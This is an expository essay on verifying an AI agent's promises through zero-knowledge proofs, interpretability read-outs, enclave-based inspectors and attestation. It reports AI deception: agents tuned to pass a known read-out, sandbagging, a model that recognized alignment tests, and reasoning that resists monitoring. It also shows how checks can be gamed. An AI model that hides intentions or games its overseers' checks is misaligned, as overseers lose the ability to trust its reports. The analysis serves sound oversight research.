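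Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The public input is (2, 1), and the secret weights are (3, −1) for the first unit and (1, −4) for the second. The units calculate 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 and 1·2 − 4·1 = −2. A common next step, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves the hidden state (5, 0). Suppose researchers have a linear read-out, a weighted sum of the hidden state, that they believe rises when the agent plans to keep its stock. Its weights are (2, 3), so here it gives 2·5 + 3·0 = 10. The predicate is that the read-out stays below 16. (Whether such a number really tracks the plan is a separate problem.)

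The multiplications and additions go straight into the circuit. ReLU isn't made of these operations, so the prover instead shows that the pairs (5, 5) and (−2, 0) both appear in a public table of permitted inputs and outputs. Liang and colleagues have the verifier recompute such tables itself, because a prover who could choose the table could choose what the network does. The read-out needs the same protection, because if Turin could choose the read-out's weights, it would choose (0, 0) and pass every time.

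Proving that the read-out is below 16 takes one more step, because numbers modulo a prime wrap around, so none is smaller than another. Suppose the prime is 101 and the read-out is 10. Turin subtracts the read-out from 15 and writes the difference, 5, as the four binary digits 0101. For each digit *b* it proves that *b*(1 − *b*) = 0, which forces the digit to be 0 or 1. If the read-out had been 17, the difference would have been −2, which is 99 modulo 101, and Turin could not have written it with four binary digits because they only go up to 15.

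This check would wrongly accept a read-out of 110, because 110 is 9 modulo 101. Solberg (2026) deals with this problem at full scale in *Sable*, a system for proving what a language model computed. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and ordinary sums inside a language model come within a factor of four of it, so every relation in the proof includes bounds that keep both sides below the prime.

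### How Lyon avoids redoing the arithmetic

A language model has billions of weights, and checking every constraint would take Lyon as long as running the model. Solberg's system and the one by Liang and colleagues both rely on sumcheck, a method that reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value.

Suppose Turin claims that four hidden numbers add up to 10. They are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the formula *T*(*a*, *b*) = 3 + *a* − 2*b* produces them when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. Turin first sends the sum over *b* with *a* left open, which is 4 + 2*a*. Lyon checks that *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 give 4 and 6, which add up to 10. Lyon then picks a random value, *a* = 7, which gives 18. Turin sends the formula with *a* fixed at 7, which is 10 − 2*b*, and Lyon checks that *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 give 10 and 8, which add up to 18. Finally, Lyon picks *b* = 20, which gives −30, or 71 modulo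 101.

Lyon now only needs to check whether *T*(7, 20) is 71, which Turin can prove against its commitment. If Turin had falsely claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random choice exposes the lie with probability at least 100/101, and the larger primes used in practice bring that probability very close to 1. Each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so a billion numbers take about thirty rounds.

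Most of what a neural network does is matrix multiplication, which consists of sums like this. Lyon starts from the claim about the final result, which here includes the predicate. Sumcheck turns it into one claim about the last layer's input and another about that layer's weights. The process repeats backward through the network until the only claims left are about the network's input, which Lyon can see, and the committed weights. As described, the exchange would leak a few sums of secret numbers. Liang and colleagues prevent this by adding a random mask to each formula and proving the final values without opening the commitment.

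Proving the predicate may add very little work. Liang and colleagues found that the model's final output layer took between 0.1 and 1.5 percent of the proving time, and they expect a different final test on the same computation to add little. Almost all the work goes into showing that the hidden state came from the committed weights.

### Inference, training and properties

Researchers have used this machinery to prove three different sorts of statement about models, and they bear on a promise in different ways.

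A proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a given output from a given input. With the read-out added, the proof would show what Turin's agent computed on one occasion.

A proof of training shows that the weights came from running a stated learning procedure on committed data. Turin could use one to show that it trained its agent only on examples of kept promises. These proofs are slow to produce because they have to cover every step of training. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen took 882 seconds for each training step of an image network with 10.1 million weights, and that Confidential-DPproof took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights. Large language models have many thousands of times more weights and take many steps to train.

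The third sort concerns a property of the finished model, and it is the closest to what Lyon wants. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes a system called PANDA that can prove a private network is locally robust at a given input, meaning that no small change to that input would change the network's answer. Such a proof covers all the inputs in that small range, not just the one somebody tested.

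zkLLMPoT also proves a property, although its name ends in the initials of "proof of training". An auditor first chooses a way of scoring the model and an acceptable range, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves that the committed model's score on them falls in the range. Choosing the texts after the commitment keeps the developer from tuning the model to the test. The score could measure how well the model predicts text, how often it refuses dangerous requests or how differently it treats two groups.

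A score on sampled texts still leaves the gap that Duclaux and colleagues identified, since the model may behave differently on texts outside the sample. The hospitals' conditional rule applies to every message Lyon might send, and none of these systems can prove a statement that broad about a language model. Until one does, Turin's best option is a proof of inference made on the night for the actual decision.

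### What it costs

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Solberg's paper on Sable, published the same month, gives figures for both systems. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and the A100, H100 and RTX PRO 6000 are Nvidia graphics processors.

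| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hardware | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch, Chen and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | One token | 2,645.5 s | 22.85 MB | CPU server, 64 threads, 4 TB of memory | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | Four models, 1.1–1.5 billion | Score on 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB | One A100 | Yes |
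| Sable, Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | One RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve, figures from Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | One token after a text of up to 1,024 | About 111 tokens of text per second | About 18.8 MB | One H100 | Yes |

Among these, FlashProve has handled the largest model. The model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token, which makes the proof easier, but in 2025 proofs at this scale still looked far off. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adapted the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 for such proofs but timed only separate components. The step that encodes word positions took 19,275 seconds.

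The rows aren't strictly comparable. ZKTorch ran on ordinary processors, while the older system zkLLM, which uses graphics processors, needed 388.3 seconds for the same Llama model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The zkLLMPoT times are sums of operations that Liang and colleagues timed separately on synthetic numbers, so nobody has yet timed a complete proof. They estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights using the same method. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, once per model.

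Sable is fast and can handle long texts, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof leaks some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a private model entirely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and a mind with secrets couldn't use it in its present form.

By default, FlashProve checks only the model's single most likely next token. That is weak evidence for a long reply, but it might be enough for the hospitals, because the answer they care about could be one word, "ship" or "keep".

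### The copy and the original

All four systems in the table prove something about a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the sums. According to Solberg, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's version disagrees with its original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

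This slightly lowers a chatbot's quality, but it could make a promise worthless, because the copy might choose to ship while the original chooses to keep. Letting the whole-number version make the decision fixes the problem, since Turin's proofs are then about the agent that acts.

If Turin doesn't do that, it also has a privacy problem, which *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains. When the copy and the original disagree, an honest prover can't produce a proof of what the original did. Whether they disagree depends on the hidden activations, so each missing proof leaks a little about them. The simulator doesn't account for this leak because it only reproduces the transcripts of proofs that take place.

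Song's alternative leaves the original model unchanged and checks a random sample of its computation, allowing for rounding. It also hides the model's private instructions and reasoning, which Turin would want. But the default settings tolerate cheating on just under half of the computation or the tokens. They are meant to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, and would give Lyon little protection when the outcome depends on one word. The prototype took 450.2 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

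### Too expensive for whom?

In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run, and found that none of the four vendors covered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Ansari put the cost for frontier models "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability" and rated the method "requires R&D", which means a timeline of roughly five to ten years.

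Ansari's vendor documents date from May, and the taxonomy refers to research demonstrations on small models. FlashProve, built by one of the four vendors, has made that part of the assessment out of date. The judgment about computing overhead has held up better. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to process the same text, which is close to two orders of magnitude. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes FlashProve as a prototype. The start-up Attestable announced its own proofs of inference in August, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

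A proof too expensive for routine commercial use can still be practical for a promise. Turin would need only one, for a decision about several pallets of medicine, whereas a company that proved every reply would bear the overhead each time. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Even if hiding the weights made it a hundred times more expensive, it would cost less than the diesel. Similarly, Scaramuzza and colleagues find full zero-knowledge proofs appropriate for audits made on demand, and methods with less overhead better for continuous auditing.

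Length is the harder limit. A proof about Turin's agent must cover its instructions, notes and history, which could easily run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. FlashProve's published figures are for 1,024 tokens. Sable handles 16,384 in 398 seconds, but without hiding anything. At that length, about half of the work goes into attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones and grows with the square of the length. With the systems of late 2026, Turin would do better to give the decision to a small agent with a short memory and prove properties of that agent.

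## From a proved property to a trustworthy intention

Suppose Turin's agent leaves the swap to a small model, commits to that model's weights and notes, and proves that the model's read-out for "plans to keep the stock" is 10, under the limit of 16. Lyon's software verifies the proof, but Lyon's agent still has to decide whether to send the truck.

Lyon must now trust two things, which one essayist on verified promises has called the kernel and the context. The kernel is the checking mechanism, which here consists of the proof system, the program that checks proofs and the computer it runs on. The context is everything else Lyon must believe before it can infer anything about the delivery from a passed check, for instance that a low read-out goes with a plan to ship.

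Either part can fail while the other is sound. In 2016 attackers used a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, to drain about $50 million. Better checking of the code might have prevented that. In 2022 the Terra stablecoin collapsed and about $45 billion of market value was lost within a week, although the code worked as written. The coin's dollar peg depended on traders' confidence in a second coin, which no check of the code could test.

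Kernels are getting better. The FlashProve team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Pogorelec reports that the team also released a fast verifier for daily use and a slow reference verifier in Lean, and that the two gave the same result on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand, a tedious job that a competent reader can do. Most of Lyon's remaining doubts concern the context, which often has no specification to check against.

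### What a read-out means

Whether the read-out tracks the plan is a question for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Ideally, researchers would answer it using a complete account of how the network works. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued such an account, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted toward work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months.

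One reason for the shift is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it is doing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Turin could easily prove that its agent's written reasoning never mentions keeping the stock, but the proof would be weaker evidence of the agent's intentions with each new model, so a useful predicate increasingly has to be about the model's activations.

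Reading activations takes the least computation when it is done with a linear map. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such map, the J++ lens, which lists the concepts a model is representing at a given layer. A proof could handle it with only multiplications and additions, like the read-out with weights (2, 3). In tests they present as preliminary, it picked out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. But it yields concepts rather than whole thoughts, so it is open to Chalmers's objection that active concepts alone don't distinguish a plan from a fear.

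A sentence can express who is keeping what. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Omitting something important worsens the reconstruction, so training favors more informative descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

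Both copies are networks with fixed weights, so in principle Turin could run the describer inside a proof, apply a fixed text classifier to the description, and reveal only that the classifier found no plan to keep the stock. Turin would have to keep the description secret, because such descriptions also reveal details like a user's gender or occupation.

The training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

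The choice of read-out also affects how much a leak would expose. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared two ways of extracting features, meaning recurring patterns in the activations, from a turn of conversation. Given features from every token, a judge model identified the right turn among ten candidates 95 percent of the time. Given features averaged over the whole turn, it did so 74 percent of the time, but it rated the averaged features the better full description in 77 percent of comparisons. Averaging seems to keep more of the gist and less of the wording, which suits selective disclosure. These figures don't measure how well the features reveal a plan to deceive.

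Lyon would need error rates for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in five plans to cheat, and that a read-out passes 95 percent of honest agents and 10 percent of cheats. Out of 100 agents, 76 honest ones and 2 cheats pass, so an agent that passes will keep its word with a probability *p* of about 0.97. That is high enough for a trade even when each side values the other's goods only ten percent more than its own, which requires a *p* of about 0.91.

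But Turin knows which read-out Lyon will use, and it can keep adjusting its agent until it passes. If every cheat does this successfully, *p* falls to 76/96, or 0.79. The drug swap is still worthwhile, since its threshold is one third, but the trade with a ten percent margin isn't. An error rate can therefore be badly misleading for agents trained to pass if it was measured on agents without that training.

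### From test cases to new ones

A predicate about behavior doesn't require interpreting activations. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) shows how to turn a loose question about a model into one with an exact answer. Its example is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test. A program has one model write 20 tasks and gives each to the model under study twice, once with a heading that announces a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the replies from 0 to 10. The predicate is true if the replies without the heading score more than 1.5 points higher on average.

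Lyon could do something similar by offering Turin's agent a series of invented swaps, each with and without a note that auditors are watching, and comparing how often the agent ships with and without the note.

Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that programs of this kind can express any well-defined question about a model's behavior or internals. Running the program gives a result, but someone still has to decide whether that result measures what its name suggests. A gap of 1.5 points could come from sandbagging, or from the heading making the model more cautious and the judge scoring cautious replies lower.

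A proved result also may not extend to new data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model could be certified as over 99 percent accurate and still score under 30 percent on fresh data of the same kind.

In their remedy, the developer commits to the model before the auditor draws the test cases. The auditor draws them independently of both the model and its training data, and the developer then proves that the committed model passes them. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under these conditions also has the property across the whole range of cases the auditor drew from, up to a small, calculable error. The remedy works for any property and would make some of the earlier schemes they reviewed secure. In the zkLLMPoT system, the auditor already picks the texts after the commitment.

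If Turin's agent would break its promise in 5 percent of swaps, it would have just under a 1 percent chance (0.95<sup>90</sup>) of keeping its promise in all of 90 independently drawn swaps. So an agent that passes all 90 probably breaks its promise in less than 5 percent of swaps. The calculation holds only if nobody chose the agent with those 90 cases in mind.

It also assumes a single attempt. If Turin submits a hundred agents, each of which would break its promise 5 percent of the time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one passes, even if Lyon draws new cases for each. Lyon therefore needs to know how many attempts came before the one that succeeded. Reusing the cases would be worse, since Turin would learn them, so Lyon needs a continuing supply of new ones. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test sets, or reuses private ones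 after the developer has learned much of their content.

Lyon learns from fresh cases how Turin's agent behaves in typical swaps, but tonight's swap might not be typical. Suppose the agent cheats only when the stock is exceptionally valuable, which happens once in a thousand swaps. The agent would pass all 90 cases more than nine times out of ten. Lyon can draw its cases from valuable swaps instead, but only if it has thought of value as a possible trigger.

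Drawing tests independently doesn't help, however many are drawn, if the agent can tell a test from the real thing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior was 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognizing tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent, even though this only partly removed the recognition.

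Lyon could copy that method and ask for a proof about Turin's agent with the pattern subtracted, but the agent that decides tonight will still have the pattern. Lyon could instead make the real offer one of the tests. Turin's agent would seal its answers to a hundred proposed swaps, Lyon would open 99 of them at random, and the hospitals would carry out the remaining one. An agent that had sealed a single "keep" would go undetected one time in a hundred. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose, and it works to the extent that Lyon can invent 99 swaps that look real to someone who knows Turin's warehouse.

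### The mind that acts

So far we have assumed that the agent that passed the check is also the one giving orders at midnight. But Turin might have a second agent in charge of the loading dock. This could happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic describes routing services that quietly substitute another model to save money, and attackers who tamper with a model's output on its way to the user. Similarly, an outside evaluator can't normally confirm that the model it tested is the one a company later deployed.

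The standard protection is to keep using the commitment after the audit. Luck and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an auditor checks a committed model and may sign the commitment. From then on, the company sends each customer an answer with a proof of inference tied to that commitment. If Turin's warehouse releases pallets only on orders with such a proof, a substitute model can't issue a valid order. Lyon would still have to trust the warehouse's lock to stop pallets from leaving without one.

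For an agent with a memory, fixing the weights isn't enough. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be the agent's whole state at step *i*, including its weights, instructions and notes, and let *x*<sub>i</sub> be what it receives at that step. A public program *F* turns these into an action *a*<sub>i</sub> and a new state:

(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>i+1</sub>) = *F*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>i</sub>).

At every step, Turin publishes a cryptographic commitment to its new state and proves that this state and its action both came from the previous committed state and the input. The commitments form a chain from the agent that made the promise to the one that carries it out. If someone deletes "honor all swaps" from the notes between steps, the next proof fails. But if an input tells Turin to forget the promise and Turin deletes the line itself, every proof still passes, because Turin followed its program. So Turin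 also has to prove at each step that the new state still has the promised property.

Learning raises the same problem for the weights. Turin can freeze them until the swap is over, but then the agent can't learn during that time. Otherwise, it must commit to the new weights and prove the property again after each update. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a 400-billion-weight model, according to Pogorelec, and that one commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. An agent that learned every night would have to repeat the commitment every night.

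A proof from last week's swap is still mathematically valid, so Turin could send it again. To prevent this, Lyon can pick a random number for each deal and require the proof's input to include it.

Copies are a harder problem, because every proof about them can be true. Turin could run five copies of an honest agent, and each could promise the same pallets to a different hospital. None would be lying, since none would know about the others. Turin could also restore the agent from a backup made before it promised anything, and start a second chain from there. To prevent both, the hospitals need a shared record in which each pallet can be promised only once and each state can have only one successor. Digital currencies keep such a record to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A shared record would let others see that Turin had made deals, even if it hid the terms.

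### Predicates that need a judge

Everything so far has assumed that a computer can work out whether the predicate is true. But Lyon might want to know that Turin's plan for the drugs is benign, and accept only an experienced pharmacist's opinion. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study claims of this type. In one of their examples, an employer has to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgment of medical records that the employer should not see. Could an AI system that holds the records prove that the physician would approve, and reveal nothing else?

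In general it can't. Suppose each possible plan is a string of *m* binary digits, which makes 2<sup>*m*</sup> plans. A judge will answer *m* questions about any plan, with 0 for "no objection" and 1 for "objection". The answers form a table with a row for each plan, and Turin claims to have a plan whose row is all zeros. Chiesa and colleagues let the judge's answers be coin tosses that stay fixed once made. A given row is then all zeros with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, so the table has one such row on average, though for large *m* there is about a 37 percent chance that it has none. Someone who has the right plan can confirm it with *m* questions, but anyone else has to search through 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows, which is infeasible when *m* is 100.

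Here is a table for *m* = 2 in which no plan passes.

| Plan | The judge's real answers | Answers that a cheating Turin pretends to have |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 1 | **0, 0** |
| 11 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Turin picks plan 10 at random and runs the software an honest prover would use. Whenever the software queries the judge, Turin supplies the answer from the right-hand column instead. The software cannot detect the substitution, so it sends Lyon exactly the messages it would send if plan 10 had passed.

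Lyon can question the real judge itself. But unless it asks about plan 10, the judge's replies and Turin's messages are the same as they would be if the right-hand column were true, so Lyon must reach the same verdict in both situations. Soundness requires Lyon to reject here, because no good plan exists, and completeness requires it to accept when the right-hand column is true. Lyon can therefore meet both requirements only by asking about plan 10. In a table of realistic size it would never find that row by luck, so the honest prover's messages must have revealed which plan to ask about, and that plan is the secret.

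The result rules out zero-knowledge protocols and also protocols that let the verifier learn part of the secret but stop it from recovering a complete plan that passes. Giving Lyon more time doesn't help either, since the argument doesn't depend on a time limit.

A second AI that argues against the first doesn't help. This arrangement, called debate, is a well-known proposal for letting a weaker judge supervise stronger systems. If both debaters know the plan, a dishonest one can reveal it to Lyon. If only Turin's agent knows it, Lyon and the opposing debater can pool what they learn, which puts them in the same position as a single verifier.

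This matters less for real promises when the judge's answers are more predictable than coin tosses. A pharmacist usually gives similar answers about similar plans. The theorem shows that no method works for every possible judge, but one might still work for a particular judge. If a model with fixed weights predicts the pharmacist well, Turin can include that model in the proof and reveal only its verdict. But Lyon then gets the model's verdict instead of the pharmacist's, and Turin can privately test plans on the model until it finds one that the model wrongly approves.

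Chiesa and colleagues also get around the impossibility by having the judge sign every answer. The judge holds a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. When Turin asks question *q*, it receives the answer *a* and a signature on the pair (*q*, *a*). Lyon can now check that an answer is genuine without repeating the question.

Turin keeps the questions, answers and signatures to itself. It gives Lyon a zero-knowledge proof that it has a plan and a set of answers that clear it, and that every signature is valid. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so the usual methods apply. Turin would have to forge a signature to make a false claim. The construction works for any judge, needs only a standard assumption about hash functions, and gives Lyon a short proof to check.

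Signed answers also help with promises that have exceptions. If Turin has promised to ship unless its cold store fails, it could use a thermometer that signs its readings to prove that the temperature crossed the agreed limit, without handing over the warehouse's records.

Turin must also show that the plan the judge approved is the one its agent will follow. Otherwise it could write a harmless plan for the judge and act on another. It should therefore prove that the approved plan is part of the committed state from which the agent acts. This is straightforward if the agent keeps its plan as a text file and its program follows that file. If the plan exists only in the activations, the judge has to rely on something like the uncertain descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce.

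The signing judge sees every question, and the question "is this plan benign?" contains the plan. Lyon learns one bit, but Turin has to show a third party the whole plan and trust it to keep quiet. Lyon has to trust the same party to sign only honest answers and guard the key. If the judge is a program, isolated hardware can run it and sign its answers, but a human judge has to read the plan. Turin could ask a pharmacist about the drugs and a lawyer about the contract so that neither sees everything, but if two parts that look harmless separately are harmful together, someone trusted has to see the whole plan.

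## Inspectors that see everything and report one answer

A sealed inspector would read Turin's plan and keep no memory of it, unlike a pharmacist, who has to read the plan to approve it and will remember it afterward. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using an AI model as the inspector.

1. Lyon and Turin agree on the model that will act as inspector, the question it will answer, the files it may read and the answers it may give, which here are "yes" and "no".
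2. They start the inspector on an isolated computer, and both check that it is the program they agreed on.
3. Turin sends in its agent's code, weights and memory, encrypted so that only the isolated computer can read them.
4. The inspector examines the agent. It can read the notes, interpret the activations or put the agent through invented swaps.
5. A filter lets out a "yes" or a "no" and blocks everything else.
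6. The computer erases the agent's files and the inspector's working memory.

Lyon thus gets the benefit of testing a copy of Turin's agent without having the copy. Shumailov and colleagues give a similar example of a regulator who suspects that a business stores customers' data unsafely. The business won't show the regulator its code, but it might show the code to a model that can only answer yes or no.

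### Vague questions and large minds

A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact predicate, but an inspector can accept a question in ordinary language, such as whether Turin's agent means to bargain in good faith. It can also notice things that Lyon wouldn't have thought to ask about. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and receives a valid proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds and burns very little gasoline. The item is an elephant. Anyone who had seen it would have known to ask how much water it drinks, as the buyer should have.

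Inspection also adds far less overhead than FlashProve. Duddu and He (2026) built a working version of the idea, and their paper, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cites benchmarks in which isolating a model slows it by less than 7 percent.

In exchange, the hospitals get a weaker guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues call it heuristic, and they think part of the weakness is permanent, because nobody can prove that an answer is correct when the question has no precise meaning. Models can get precise questions wrong too. When Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, judged whether colorings of small graphs obeyed a simple rule, it was right only 35 percent of the time. It succeeded more often at writing code to check them, so an inspector should probably leave exact questions to ordinary programs.

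A failure could also do more damage, because the inspector's computer holds the whole mind and one flaw in its isolation could expose all of it.

### What the hardware signs

The isolated computer would probably be a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Phones use enclaves to guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that nearly half of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain come from systems that use such hardware.

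Since neither hospital can look inside, both need evidence that the right program is running. The hardware supplies it through attestation. When a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. This hash is the measurement. Lyon then sends a nonce, a fresh random number that rules out replays, and the hardware signs the two together:

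*σ* = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(Hash(program), nonce).

The signing key *sk* stays inside the hardware. Lyon computes the hash of the agreed inspector for itself and compares it with the signed hash. In Duddu and He's system, the hardware also signs hashes of the model's weights, the input and the answer, which ties each "yes" to a particular model without revealing the model.

Lyon has to trust the company that vouches for the key, which is Intel for Intel's enclaves and Amazon for Amazon's. A valid signature shows which program ran, but not whether that program is good at detecting cheats. It also doesn't show that Turin sent in the agent that will run the loading dock, or that the agent's notes are true. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that a trusted computer can confirm which website a weather report came from, but not that it rained.

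The signature also means little if the hardware is faulty. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation from an agent's program to its graphics processor, underlying model and any add-on weights. But the design assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that leak from a working machine. Researchers have already demonstrated several side-channel attacks on enclaves, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall*.

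The machine's location therefore matters. If it is in Turin, the hospital's technicians could tamper with it to forge a "yes", and if it is in Lyon, the technicians there could try to read the mind inside. A cloud company's data center is the obvious compromise, but then both hospitals have to trust the company.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret such arrangements can protect. They split the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting any one provider's breach, *C* the penalty each colluder pays if the theft comes to light, and *ω* the value of the secret. The colluders escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so stealing doesn't pay as long as

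*ω* ≤ *kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *p* is one half and *C* is €1 million, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to €1 million, and a scheme that takes three colluders to break can protect a secret worth €21 million. For the hospitals, *ω* is the value of everything in the agent's mind, which may be far more than the pallets are worth.

### A guardrail that proves it ran

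*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured how this works in practice. In its scenario, a developer offers an AI agent online and says a guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe or false replies, reviews everything the agent does. Users can't tell whether this is true, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and load the program into one of Amazon's enclaves, which measures it. The developer loads the private agent after that, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent. The wrapper passes everything going into and out of the agent through the guardrail. If a user asks for proof, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can check the measurement against the public code and the hash against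 the conversation.

Generating replies and running the guardrail took 25 to 38 percent longer than on an ordinary machine. Each signature took about a tenth of a second to produce. The machine cost 19 cents per hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical one for such an agent. In simulated attacks, users' checks caught every altered guardrail, signature and reply.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can practice against it until something gets through. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions. Their own agent called a model outside the enclave, so whoever ran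 that model could see what the agent sent it.

When an agent makes a promise, this design has one advantage over a single examination, because the guardrail is still in place when the agent acts. Turin could run its agent behind a public program that blocks any order to hold back the truck. Lyon would then have less need to know what the agent intends. But a guardrail can't make the agent give an order, so the truck would have to leave by default.

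### What forgetting makes possible

Erasing the inspector's memory protects Turin and can also make new bargains possible. Schlegel and Sun imagine a "pill X" that erases chosen memories and leaves a reminder that it has done so. In their model, the other players can see someone take the pill, and that person can then no longer tell apart situations that differ only in what they have forgotten. People can't erase chosen memories, but a program can if the information never leaves the enclave.

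One use is selling information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer won't pay for information without seeing it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. In Schlegel and Sun's example, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays through a go-between and then reads the list. If it doesn't want the list, its officers take the pill to forget what they read, and the KGB gets its money back.

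Stephenson and colleagues describe a version that software could carry out. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two bargain. If they agree, the investor pays and receives the invention. If not, the enclave deletes everything. Suppose the inventor could get only 40 percent of the invention's full value by herself. Without protection, she reveals nothing, so she gets 40 percent and the investor gets nothing. In the enclave, they split the other 60 percent equally, so she gets 70 percent and the investor gets 30 percent. This assumes the agents are faithful, although a cap on the investor's budget and the inventor's right to refuse limit the harm from mistakes.

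Forgetting could also prevent the war in the earlier example, where a strong country kept inspectors out because they would have seen its weak point. Schlegel and Sun suggest that each country send a general to tour the other's bases, negotiate the outcome and then forget what he saw.

But forgetting doesn't always help everyone. Schlegel and Sun also describe a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. She knows only that the item's value to him each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she remembers him, buying on the first day raises his price on the second, so he is reluctant to buy. In equilibrium, she charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. He buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him, and she earns 0.45 on average. If she takes the pill, she charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average.

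However, the customer's average gain falls by 0.075, from 0.325 to 0.25, which is more than she gains. Similarly, a carpet seller can't wear down a buyer who visibly forgets how long they have been haggling, so in one equilibrium the seller accepts the buyer's low offer. Like other commitments, forgetting can merely improve one side's bargaining position.

### Agents that can't tell where they are

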